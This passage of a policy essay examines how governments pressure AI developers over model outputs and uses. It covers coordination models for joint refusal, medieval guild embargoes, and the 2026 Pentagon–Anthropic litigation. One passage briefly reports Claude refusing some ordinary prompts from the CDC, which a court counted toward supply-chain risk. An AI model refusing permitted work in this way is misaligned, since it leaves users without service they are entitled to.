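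The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative acts, and the Congressional Research Service mentions a case in which a member used this protection against a claim of coercion. It would almost certainly cover Marsha Blackburn's remark at a Senate hearing that Google should shut down Gemma, so Google probably could not have sued her over it.

The companies also depend on government. Within days of the Missouri letters, Platformer noted that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had won defense contracts worth up to $200 million each. Missouri had no say in those contracts, but the Trump administration did, and a lawsuit defending a chatbot's right to rank Trump last would have annoyed it. Litigation also gives the other side access to a company's files. Douek told Platformer that officials who send such letters often want internal emails in which employees mock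 conservatives, so that they can publish them to embarrass the company. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, subpoenaed 16 technology companies about possible Biden-era censorship of their AI products.

Companies do sometimes sue governments, as Google did with Mississippi, Anthropic with the Pentagon, and xAI with Colorado over its AI law. But xAI was challenging a published statute, and the Justice Department backed it within weeks. A developer that has received only a vague request from an official whose cooperation it will need next year has much less reason to sue, even if it has a good case.

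### Bills that would open the courts

The U.S. Congress is considering a partial remedy, the *JAWBONE Act* (2026), which Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced in June. The bill would prohibit federal agencies and employees from coercing, or trying to coerce, broadcasters, online services and AI providers into changing lawful expression. For AI, this includes adding, altering or removing content that a system generates.

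As introduced, the bill addresses several of the gaps directly:

- **Damages.** Anyone harmed by a violation could recover compensation and legal costs, though not punitive damages. The government would normally pay on its employee's behalf.
- **Evidence.** When the government asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge could first allow up to 30 days of limited discovery, and extend it once by up to 30 more. A plaintiff like Aaron could use that time to find out what officials told Apple.
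- **Secrecy.** Agencies would have to log their communications with these companies about expression and submit them to a portal. Classified information and material on child sexual abuse are exempt.

The bill also exempts instructions about an agency's own official use of an AI system, which roughly matches the constitutional line on purchasing.

It would not have helped with the Missouri letters, because it covers only federal officials. A state attorney general could sue under it on behalf of residents but could not be sued under it. It defines coercion as harmful or unfavorable action, or the threat or hint of it, so it may not cover officials who offer rewards, though the Court in *Vullo* treated rewards as equally suspect. It also protects only expression that the First Amendment already covers. If courts decide that a chatbot's answers are not speech, its AI provisions will protect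 very little.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version by 18 votes to 10 on 16 September. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to remove AI providers from the bill. According to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026), she gave the example of an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining uranium enrichment. The bill exempts enforcement of existing federal law, but no federal law sets standards for AI, so she feared someone could sue the employee. Her amendment failed by 15 votes to 13, though Cruz promised to keep working on how the bill applies to AI.

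Cantwell's example is somewhat overstated, since a request without a threat is not coercion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) supports the bill partly because it leaves officials free to share information and respond to emergencies. But the definition includes merely implying that something bad could happen, so cautious government employees might withhold some useful warnings about dangerous outputs for fear of how a judge would interpret them.

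A bill from Eric Schmitt, a Republican senator from Missouri, would put pressure on the companies instead. As Roll Call describes it, a social media platform would lose its Section 230 protection if it made content decisions because of government communications, except for legitimate law enforcement or national security. That would give platforms a financial reason to refuse government requests. It could also punish a platform for giving in to officials who had left it little choice, or for acting on a useful public-health warning.

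### Where the demand is itself a statute

The American cases help only where the official lacks the power to give an order. In many countries a statute gives officials that power, and a company has to challenge the statute or the way officials use it. X brought such a challenge in India. Since 2024 Indian officials have sent takedown notices to platforms through a government portal called Sahyog. They rely on a section of the Information Technology Act under which a platform can lose its immunity for users' posts if it ignores a notice. X argued that this bypassed another section of the Act, whose safeguards include written reasons and review by a committee.

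In September 2025 the High Court of Karnataka rejected the challenge. It held that X, as a foreign company, could not invoke the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to Indian citizens. X said it would appeal. The government later let only more senior officials send notices, but in February 2026 it cut the time for removing content from 36 hours to three.

If other Indian courts follow this ruling, neither OpenAI nor Google's American parent company would have a free-speech claim of its own there, whether they sued separately or together. The right would belong to their Indian users, who usually don't see the notices.

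## Why a developer alone may give way, and when several would not

A developer that decides not to sue still has to decide whether to comply. That decision depends on how much refusing would hurt it, which may depend on how many competitors also refuse. A small example with invented numbers helps show when a group of developers would keep refusing.

### Five developers and one demand

Suppose five developers receive the same demand, perhaps to stop their models from ranking presidents. Complying would do each developer 4 units of harm, through lost user trust, lower staff morale and diverted engineering time. The government can inflict 12 units of harm in total, because its lawyers and political attention are limited, and it divides the 12 equally among the companies that refuse.

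| Companies refusing | Cost to each that refuses | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 4 |

A developer that expects to refuse alone gives way, because it would lose 12 by refusing and 4 by complying. If it expects the other four to refuse, it holds out, because it would then lose only 2.4 by refusing. "All comply" and "all refuse" are both stable, because no company gains by switching alone. All five would prefer to refuse together, but whether they do depends on what each expects the others to do.

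Each company wants to refuse as long as enough of the others do, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would do better by giving way whatever the others did. If a developer thinks each of the other four will refuse with probability *p*, independently, its expected cost of refusing is 12 × (1 − (1 − *p*)⁵) / (5*p*). This falls below 4 once *p* is above about 59 percent, so the developer needs to be fairly confident that its competitors will refuse, but not certain.

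A coalition also matters only against medium-sized threats, because one company will refuse alone if the total punishment is below 4, and five can hold out together only if it is below 20. Some developers will refuse alone even when others wouldn't because complying would harm them unusually badly, which may be why xAI was willing to sue Colorado. But one such company isn't enough to persuade the rest, because a second that joined it would bear 6, which is still worse than complying. Three of the five would have to be set on refusing before the other two would be better off refusing as well.

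In *When Brute Force Fails*, Kleiman (2005) applies the same arithmetic to crime. He argues that when the capacity to punish is limited, more offenders means less punishment for each, which encourages more offending. A neighborhood can therefore settle into either a high or a low crime rate. The comparison is also a warning about coordination, because safety in numbers would protect five companies defying a good child-safety law just as well as five defying Missouri's attorney general.

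### How a government could break the group

If the government can impose a loss of 12 on *every* company that refuses, refusing together protects no one. Whatever the others do, each company faces a loss of 12 if it refuses and 4 if it complies, so joint refusal fails.

Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the punishment. Andrew Bailey could send letters to four companies as easily as to one, but suing Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Meta at once would have strained a state attorney general's office. A regulator can order internet providers to block five chatbots almost as easily as one, though it may hesitate to leave the public without a chatbot. An agency can easily cancel any one vendor's contract, but canceling them all would leave it without a model.

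Officials also have no reason to divide the punishment equally. Suppose they announce that the whole 12 will fall on whichever refuser comes first in the alphabet. If the five are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, then Anthropic would lose 12 by refusing and only 4 by complying, so it complies. Google is now first, so it complies too, and so on down to xAI. The government gets everything it wanted without punishing anyone. Kleiman recommends that police do much the same by concentrating on a few targets, telling them so, and moving on once they comply. He and Beau Kilmer later argued in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009) that concentrating sanctions requires less punishment than "equal opportunity" enforcement.

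This is a serious problem, but the coalition has two possible defenses. The other members could share the target's burden, which would bring each company's share back to 2.4. That works for legal fees but much less well for a lost contract or lost access to officials. The target could also sue, because an official who openly singles out a company for refusing to change its chatbot's answers supplies the evidence of coercion that plaintiffs usually lack.

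Rewards can be more effective than threats. If the government offers a contract worth 3 to whoever complies, a developer that complies loses 1 instead of 4. Even when all five refuse together, each loses 2.4, so every member would rather leave the group and the joint refusal fails. Any contract worth more than 1.6 has this effect.

If there is only one such contract, however, one company takes it and the other four lose 3 each. Those four keep refusing, because complying without a contract would still lose them 4. But a government that needed only one willing supplier now has one. A single defection therefore matters more when the government wants to buy a model than when it wants to change what every chatbot tells the public.

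Joining a coalition may increase the punishment. An official who would have let five quiet refusals pass may feel obliged to respond to a joint declaration, and can portray it as a few rich companies conspiring against an elected government. A shared office or mailing list also gives investigators one place to send a subpoena. If going public as a group raised the total punishment from 12 to 21, each of the five developers would bear 4.2 and would rather comply.

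### Why private sympathy is not enough

All five chief executives might privately find the demand outrageous and be willing to refuse if the others did, yet still comply because none of them knows what the others think. A well-connected lawyer could visit each one separately and truthfully report that the other four feel the same way, but some doubt would remain. Meta's chief executive would know that Google's chief executive wants to refuse, but not whether Google had heard the same about Meta. If it hadn't, Google might give way because it expects to stand alone, leaving Meta with one fewer ally. A second round of visits would remove that doubt but leave a smaller one, about whether Google knows that Meta has been reassured.

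If the five announce their positions together in public, these doubts disappear, because each can see that the others heard. Their positions are then common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Employees of rival labs tried something like this with an open letter in 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, although employees can't commit their companies.

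In the original example, a company's public announcement that it will refuse is believable because a company that secretly plans to comply loses 4 whatever its competitors do, so it gains nothing by encouraging them to refuse. If there is a valuable contract to win, however, the company has a reason to lie, because it may get better terms as the only willing supplier. Public statements may therefore be enough against a limited threat, but the companies would probably need an agreement with penalties for leaving if the government offers a reward.

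Common knowledge can also come from something that was not meant to create it. Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* starts from Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an outcome that people choose because they expect others to choose it. A court ruling, a developer's published rules or an earlier refusal could create one. Silence could also create one. When no AI company publicly defended its chatbot against the Missouri letters, every developer could see that the others were keeping quiet.

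Officials also have a coordination problem. An attorney general who wants to punish a company needs staff to write the subpoenas, and an agency head needs contracting officers to cancel the contract. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundations of the Rule of Law*, study administrators whose superiors ask them to violate human rights, and find that widely known legal limits can help by changing what administrators expect of one another. An official who thinks colleagues will also refuse an illegal order is more willing to refuse it. If this applies to retaliation against AI developers, publicizing the law on government coercion could reduce the total punishment below 12.

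### Agreeing on what counts as a transgression

The five developers in the example agreed that the demand was objectionable. Real developers will often disagree, and a government can exploit that. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats such disagreement as the central difficulty in restraining any ruler.

In Weingast's basic model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. If both resist an abuse, the ruler has to back down or lose power. If only one resists, it fails and is worse off for having tried. The ruler can therefore rob one group and share some of the proceeds with the other, which then has good reason not to resist. The two groups also have different interests, so they may sincerely disagree about whether the ruler has done anything wrong. Weingast concludes that limits on a government last only if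 they are self-enforcing, meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect them. That requires citizens to agree on which acts they will all resist.

Weingast's main historical case is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II stripped his Whig opponents of local power, and the Tories mostly went along. When his successor, James II, turned on the Tories as well, the two parties combined against him, and in 1689 they set down in the Declaration of Rights which royal acts they would not accept. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) notes that constitutions often come out of crises like this one. That is discouraging for AI developers, who may agree on which demands to refuse only after officials of both parties have hurt several of them.

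The narrow rule proposed earlier, against changing answers about officials at those officials' request, could give developers a shared limit before that happens. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that people can punish wrongdoing together only if they share a public scheme for deciding what deserves punishment, and that the scheme must be stable, open, clear and universal. The narrow rule meets those standards fairly well, but a pledge to resist "political bias" would meet them poorly because each company would read it differently.

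Weingast's citizens, however, can bring down a ruler if they unite. Even together, five AI companies can only withhold their cooperation or their products, so their position is closer to that of foreign merchants in a medieval port.

### Merchants who stayed away

The ruler of a trading city could promise foreign merchants safety and then rob them, or let the townspeople do it. In 1994 Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued that merchant guilds deterred this by threatening joint embargoes. Greif later restated the argument in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

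A merchant who had been robbed could always stay away, but this deterred the ruler only while trade was small. Once trade reaches the volume that creates the most value, one merchant more or less makes almost no difference to total trade, and so to the ruler's tax revenue. Cheating a few merchants then saves the ruler the cost of protecting them and loses almost no future revenue. Even if each victim persuades ten friends to stay away, the ruler loses only a handful of merchants, who add little to that revenue.

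If a guild can get *every* merchant to stay away, the ruler has to consider what merchants are worth on average. Let *c* be the cost of protecting a unit of trade, τ the tax on it, and δ the weight the ruler puts on next year's income compared with this year's. The threat of an embargo can then keep the ruler honest if

*c* ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (τ − *c*).

The left side is what the ruler saves by cheating once, and the right side is the future profit that an embargo would destroy. If protection costs 3, the tax is 5 and δ is 0.9, the ruler would save 3 now and lose 18 in future profit.

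An agency that can choose among five similar models loses little by dropping one, but it would lose a great deal if all five withdrew. This explains why a lone developer is weak better than the shared punishment does.

The same model also predicts that the embargo becomes more tempting to break as more merchants join it. When most merchants stay away, goods become scarce, and one who trades anyway can get an unusually good deal. He can trust the ruler to honor it because he has become valuable. In the five-developer example, the contract's value could therefore rise above 3 as more companies refuse, so members would be more tempted to leave as the coalition started to succeed.

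Bruges's conflicts with German merchants show how much this mattered. In 1280 the Germans, with most of the other foreign traders, moved their business to nearby Aardenburg because Bruges kept violating their privileges. They returned after two years of negotiation with a new agreement. Bruges kept its word to the well-organized Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans, whose local organization controlled only the merchants who were in the city at the time.

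The German towns then became better at holding their members to an embargo. When Bremen refused to join one against Norway in 1284, the others shut its merchants out of all the German trading offices abroad. They also posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers, and Norway ran short of food and made amends. A German embargo of Bruges from 1307 to 1309 worked without help from other nations. During another, in 1358, Bruges offered special privileges to Cologne, a member of the German league (the Hansa), and to Kampen, an outsider. Kampen accepted but Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms two years later.

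Greif concludes that a guild often needed power over its own members as well as a way to coordinate them. Guilds usually had exclusive trading rights at home, and a merchant who broke an embargo could lose those rights. Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, disagree. In their version of the model, embargoes could hold without internal enforcement, as long as the guild could restrict its membership.

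AI developers have no comparable power over one another. If Google complied with a demand, OpenAI couldn't take away its right to sell in California. Developers could try writing penalties into a contract, but they would then depend on courts, which are part of the state, to enforce them. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk, 2019) describes a similar problem for elites, who want to stop the state from abusing its power but rely on it to punish defectors among them. The German merchants largely escaped this problem because their home towns punished defectors and Bruges had no say in it. American developers resisting Washington have no friendly government to do the same for them.

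### What else the guilds did

The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie (2014) rejects this favorable picture in *The Economics of Guilds*. She argues that guilds mainly obtained monopolies for their members and gave rulers a share of the profits in return for enforcing them. Guilds pressed foreign rulers to provide security, but also to discriminate against competitors. Merchants outside the guilds easily got guarantees of safety too. The most successful trading centers, including the Champagne fairs, Antwerp and Amsterdam, protected all merchants rather than selling protection to favored groups.

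Greif and Ogilvie both cite the Pisan attack on Genoese merchants in Constantinople in 1162. Greif treats it as an example of the insecurity that guilds helped to remedy. Ogilvie describes the attackers as a thousand members of the Pisan merchant guild and sees the attack as an example of insecurity that guilds caused.

Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, add an objection to the embargo theory itself. Most large trading centers had half a dozen foreign guilds, which fought one another over privileges. If a ruler mistreated only one, the others were unlikely to join a boycott and might welcome the extra business. Dessí and Ogilvie also point out that most guilds were local associations with no foreign ruler to restrain.

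Greif's main reply is that a pure cartel theory doesn't explain why powerful rulers helped foreign merchants organize against them. Rulers would hardly have done so unless they gained something, such as more trade. Dessí and Ogilvie answer that rulers did gain, because a guild that paid a fixed sum for its monopoly was easier to tax than hundreds of separate traders. Greif accepts that the Hansa later crushed rival groups and that its later embargoes were mostly about privileges.

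Ogilvie makes the stronger case about how guilds affected the wider economy. Even so, joint withdrawals from Bruges seem to have changed the city's behavior, though a few successes can't show how often embargoes worked. Her account also matters to premise 5, because a government can offer a united group of companies something, such as rules that keep out new competitors, in exchange for cooperation on what models say, rather than fight the group or break it up.

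### Unequal members and willing outsiders

The five developers in the example are identical, which makes their coalition look more stable than a real one would be. If their individual costs of complying were instead 2, 2.8, 3.6, 5.8 and 5.8, the average would still be 4, but the coalition would collapse. With all five refusing, each bears 2.4, so the company with a cost of 2 complies. The remaining four bear 3 each, so the company with a cost of 2.8 complies. The other three now bear 4 each, which is too much for the one with a cost of 3.6. The last two would bear 6 each, so they comply as well, although they would have kept refusing if the first company had.

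Companies do differ in this way. Google and Microsoft have large businesses besides AI that officials can threaten, while a smaller company may depend more on a single government contract. Some members may also agree with the demand. A coalition might do better to leave out its least committed company from the start, because the other four would then know that there were only four of them. In this example the four would still fail, but they would hold if their costs were all above 3.

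Outsiders can weaken a coalition. A foreign developer might accept terms that American companies refuse. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, is a more convenient substitute because a government can retrain it without asking the developer. But an outsider may not be able to replace everything the coalition withholds. Kampen traded with Bruges during the Hansa's embargo and didn't save Bruges from it, presumably because Kampen couldn't replace all the missing trade. A substitute model also has to be good enough, and an American agency would hardly move sensitive work to DeepSeek to punish OpenAI.

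The danger from outsiders also depends on what the government wants. If an agency wants a chatbot for its own website that won't contradict the president, any competent supplier can provide it, and five refusals may achieve nothing. But Bailey objected to the answers that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI were giving millions of people. An outsider couldn't change those answers. It could only win over the chatbots' users, which would take much longer unless the government also blocked the chatbots whose developers refused.

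## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a test

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut the company off from all federal business. The dispute was about what a customer may do with a model, not the opinions the model expresses, so it only indirectly tests how developers would respond to demands about what their models say. But it is the best-documented case of a developer refusing the American government while its rivals had to decide whether to do the same. That makes it useful for judging whether a developer gives in when it acts alone and whether several would keep refusing if they acted together.

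### Two refusals and a deadline

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts events that are mostly undisputed. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was one of four developers that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks targets without a person deciding. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

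In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He said Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose targets when a mistake could kill people. He also said AI made it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect them much.

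Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and indispensable.

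Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including business unrelated to their military work. Within days, agencies with no role in defense, including the one that oversees housing finance, stopped using Claude. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei sent him new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

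The Pentagon had a reasonable argument for its original demand, since voters can hold a president responsible for a military operation but have no such power over a software vendor. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor the military depends on should not keep control over lawful military uses. Anthropic answered that it had never tried to approve individual operations and would help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Someone could agree with the Pentagon about the contract and still object to what it did after Anthropic refused.

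### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but said it had the same limits as Anthropic on surveillance and autonomous weapons, plus one on automated high-stakes decisions. It relied on existing law and Pentagon policy to enforce these limits, and on running the model only from the cloud and keeping its own safety systems and security-cleared staff involved. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause in early March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and should offer the same terms to every developer.

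xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard before Anthropic's deadline. Google later agreed to classified use for "any lawful government purpose", according to press reports in April. The agreement reportedly stated that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations. It also reportedly required Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asked. That term is closer to an output demand than anything in Anthropic's dispute, because filters determine what a model will refuse to say.

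Whether OpenAI broke ranks depends on how much its safeguards are worth. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them, though he later apologized for the memo's tone. OpenAI could answer that it had secured the same protections without a fight. The difference matters most where the law is permissive, since a limit that depends on existing law doesn't stop surveillance that the law allows. An agreement among developers to refuse would have had to specify beforehand whether a member could sign "all lawful uses" if it also got assurances.

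### Employees, companies and briefs

Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their companies' leaders to "put aside their differences" and continue to refuse permission for the two uses. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines* counted about 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the total at more than 200 and reported that the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450 signatories, almost 400 of them from Google, and said about half had given their names. The total eventually approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign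 open letter*. That is a small part of Google's workforce, though a more significant one if many of the signatories build the models. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had voiced support for Anthropic's position.

The letter's main argument, in a passage Reece (2026) quotes, was that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. This strategy would work only if "none of us know where the others stand", so the letter was meant to create a shared understanding, which is the same idea as common knowledge in the model of joint refusal.

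The argument fits the employees better than their companies. An engineer at Google may well not have known how many people at OpenAI agreed with her. But Amodei had announced Anthropic's position the day before OpenAI signed, so everyone in the industry knew it. OpenAI signed even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told his staff that the company shared Anthropic's two limits. The two companies knew more about each other's positions than the letter assumed, but that was not enough to keep them united once OpenAI could get the contract on terms it found acceptable.

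The companies did more for Anthropic in court, though mostly indirectly. In Anthropic's California case, Microsoft filed a brief in its own name. It sells technology to the Pentagon and uses Claude in its products, so it had a direct interest in the outcome. In the parallel case in Washington, the court lists 15 briefs supporting Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supporting the government. No rival developer of general-purpose models is on that list under its own name. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed "in their personal capacities". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists other briefs from former military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil-liberties groups and four technology trade associations.

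Companies such as Google belong to the trade associations behind TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), so they could oppose the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic without inviting the president's attention. The brief argued that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures and had burdened the whole industry over a dispute with one company. A business that had accepted the Pentagon's terms could agree with both arguments. Companies could more easily unite against the punishment than behind Anthropic's refusal of those terms, because any contractor might be punished in the same way.

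### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. As Parloff explains, the suit in California challenged a designation under one law, and the suit in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, challenged a second designation made at about the same time under the other. The California suit also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

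| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and one designation | The other designation |
| Whose sabotage the statute covers | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the measures | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Final ruling | 27 August: largely for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2-1 |
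| Why the government acted, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

In March, four weeks after the president's order, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that restored the position before 27 February. It did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to grant the same interim relief. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war. The court agreed to expedite the case and asked whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivering them. The law firm Jones Walker pointed out that Lin had already accepted the company's evidence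 on that question. MeriTalk reported that the two rulings left Anthropic unable to have Pentagon contracts but free to continue working with other agencies.

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on three main grounds:

- **Retaliation.** Anthropic had criticized the government on a matter of public concern, and the government punished it for that. Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the Pentagon's own risk memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public.
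- **Due process.** The government took away Anthropic's right to compete for federal work, and branded it an adversary, without a hearing. A hearing would have been useful, because the memo assumed that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.
- **Administrative law.** Anthropic didn't meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, and nothing in the statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors' unrelated business with it. The designation was also arbitrary, and the Pentagon admitted procedural errors.

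Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled in favor of a few agencies that had not acted against the company or had taken only interim measures. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal.

Four weeks later the appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion, according to the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it a contract anyway. Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic turned down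 the term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she found that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, and she did not address the speech question. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic would have kept its contract if it had signed. It doesn't explain why a company that refuses a military contract term should also lose its business with the housing-finance agency, or with a contractor that uses Claude for payroll. Lin had to judge those broader measures, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, under a statute with a looser definition of risk. These differences make the two outcomes easier to reconcile than the two accounts of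 why Hegseth acted. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the appeals court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats.

The appeals court's ruling also brings the dispute closer to the question of what models say. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit treated the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, including its training on a published "constitution" of values, as part of the risk. The majority noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin had looked at one such episode, in which the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that Anthropic had promptly helped to fix the problem and that nobody had suspected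 malice.

If a model's trained refusals can help justify excluding its maker, agencies have a new way to object to those refusals. The statute still requires a risk to national security, so officials could hardly use it against an unflattering answer about the president, but they might use it if a model declined to draft propaganda for a military campaign. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

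On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It warned that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

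### The government's other levers

While the lawsuits continued, the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and briefed officials at several agencies. Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House on 17 April. Lin cited news reports saying that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the model. A company that refuses alone has more bargaining power when it makes something the government can't easily get elsewhere.

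Anthropic was still exposed to officials whom neither lawsuit restrained. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not allow them back until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) discusses this alongside a June executive order that asks developers to give the government early access to their models but disclaims any licensing requirement, and concludes that the government has a licensing system in practice. The withdrawal may have had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. Even so, a department that can take a company's best products off the market for almost three weeks has more leverage over it than a customer with a $200 million agreement.

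After that, developers had good reason to keep their disagreements with the government quiet. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. When Lin ruled in Anthropic's favor in August, its spokesperson said the company was pleased and remained focused on "working productively with the government". Anthropic was still fighting in court, but its public language was much milder than Amodei's leaked memo.

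### What happened to the lone refuser

Anthropic is a clear exception to the claim that a developer acting alone gives way. It knew about the threatened designation for three days before the deadline and still refused. But it had an unusual amount to lose by complying. It told the court that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started the company. Its competitors had also faced the "any lawful use" policy, and none of the three that reached terms insisted on Anthropic's contractual prohibitions. One refusal out of four is compatible with a weaker claim, that most developers give way when acting alone but a few with strong commitments don't.

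The refusal was expensive, though less so than it first appeared. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred worried business customers contacted it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The injunction then suspended most of the measures, and the government later cited reports of Anthropic's growing revenue to argue that the company had not suffered. Refusing also brought some benefit, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps the day after Trump's order.

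The companies never tried to resist together, so the case is less informative about whether several developers would hold together than about how a government can prevent them from trying. The Pentagon set a public deadline for one company, threatened it with severe punishment, and had contracts ready for the others. Lin thought the punishment was meant as a public example, presumably for other AI companies and defense contractors. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because it needed a capable model for its systems but didn't need every developer to supply one. A single defection helps officials less when they want to change every chatbot's answers, so OpenAI's agreement is weaker evidence against joint resistance to output demands than against joint resistance to purchasing terms.

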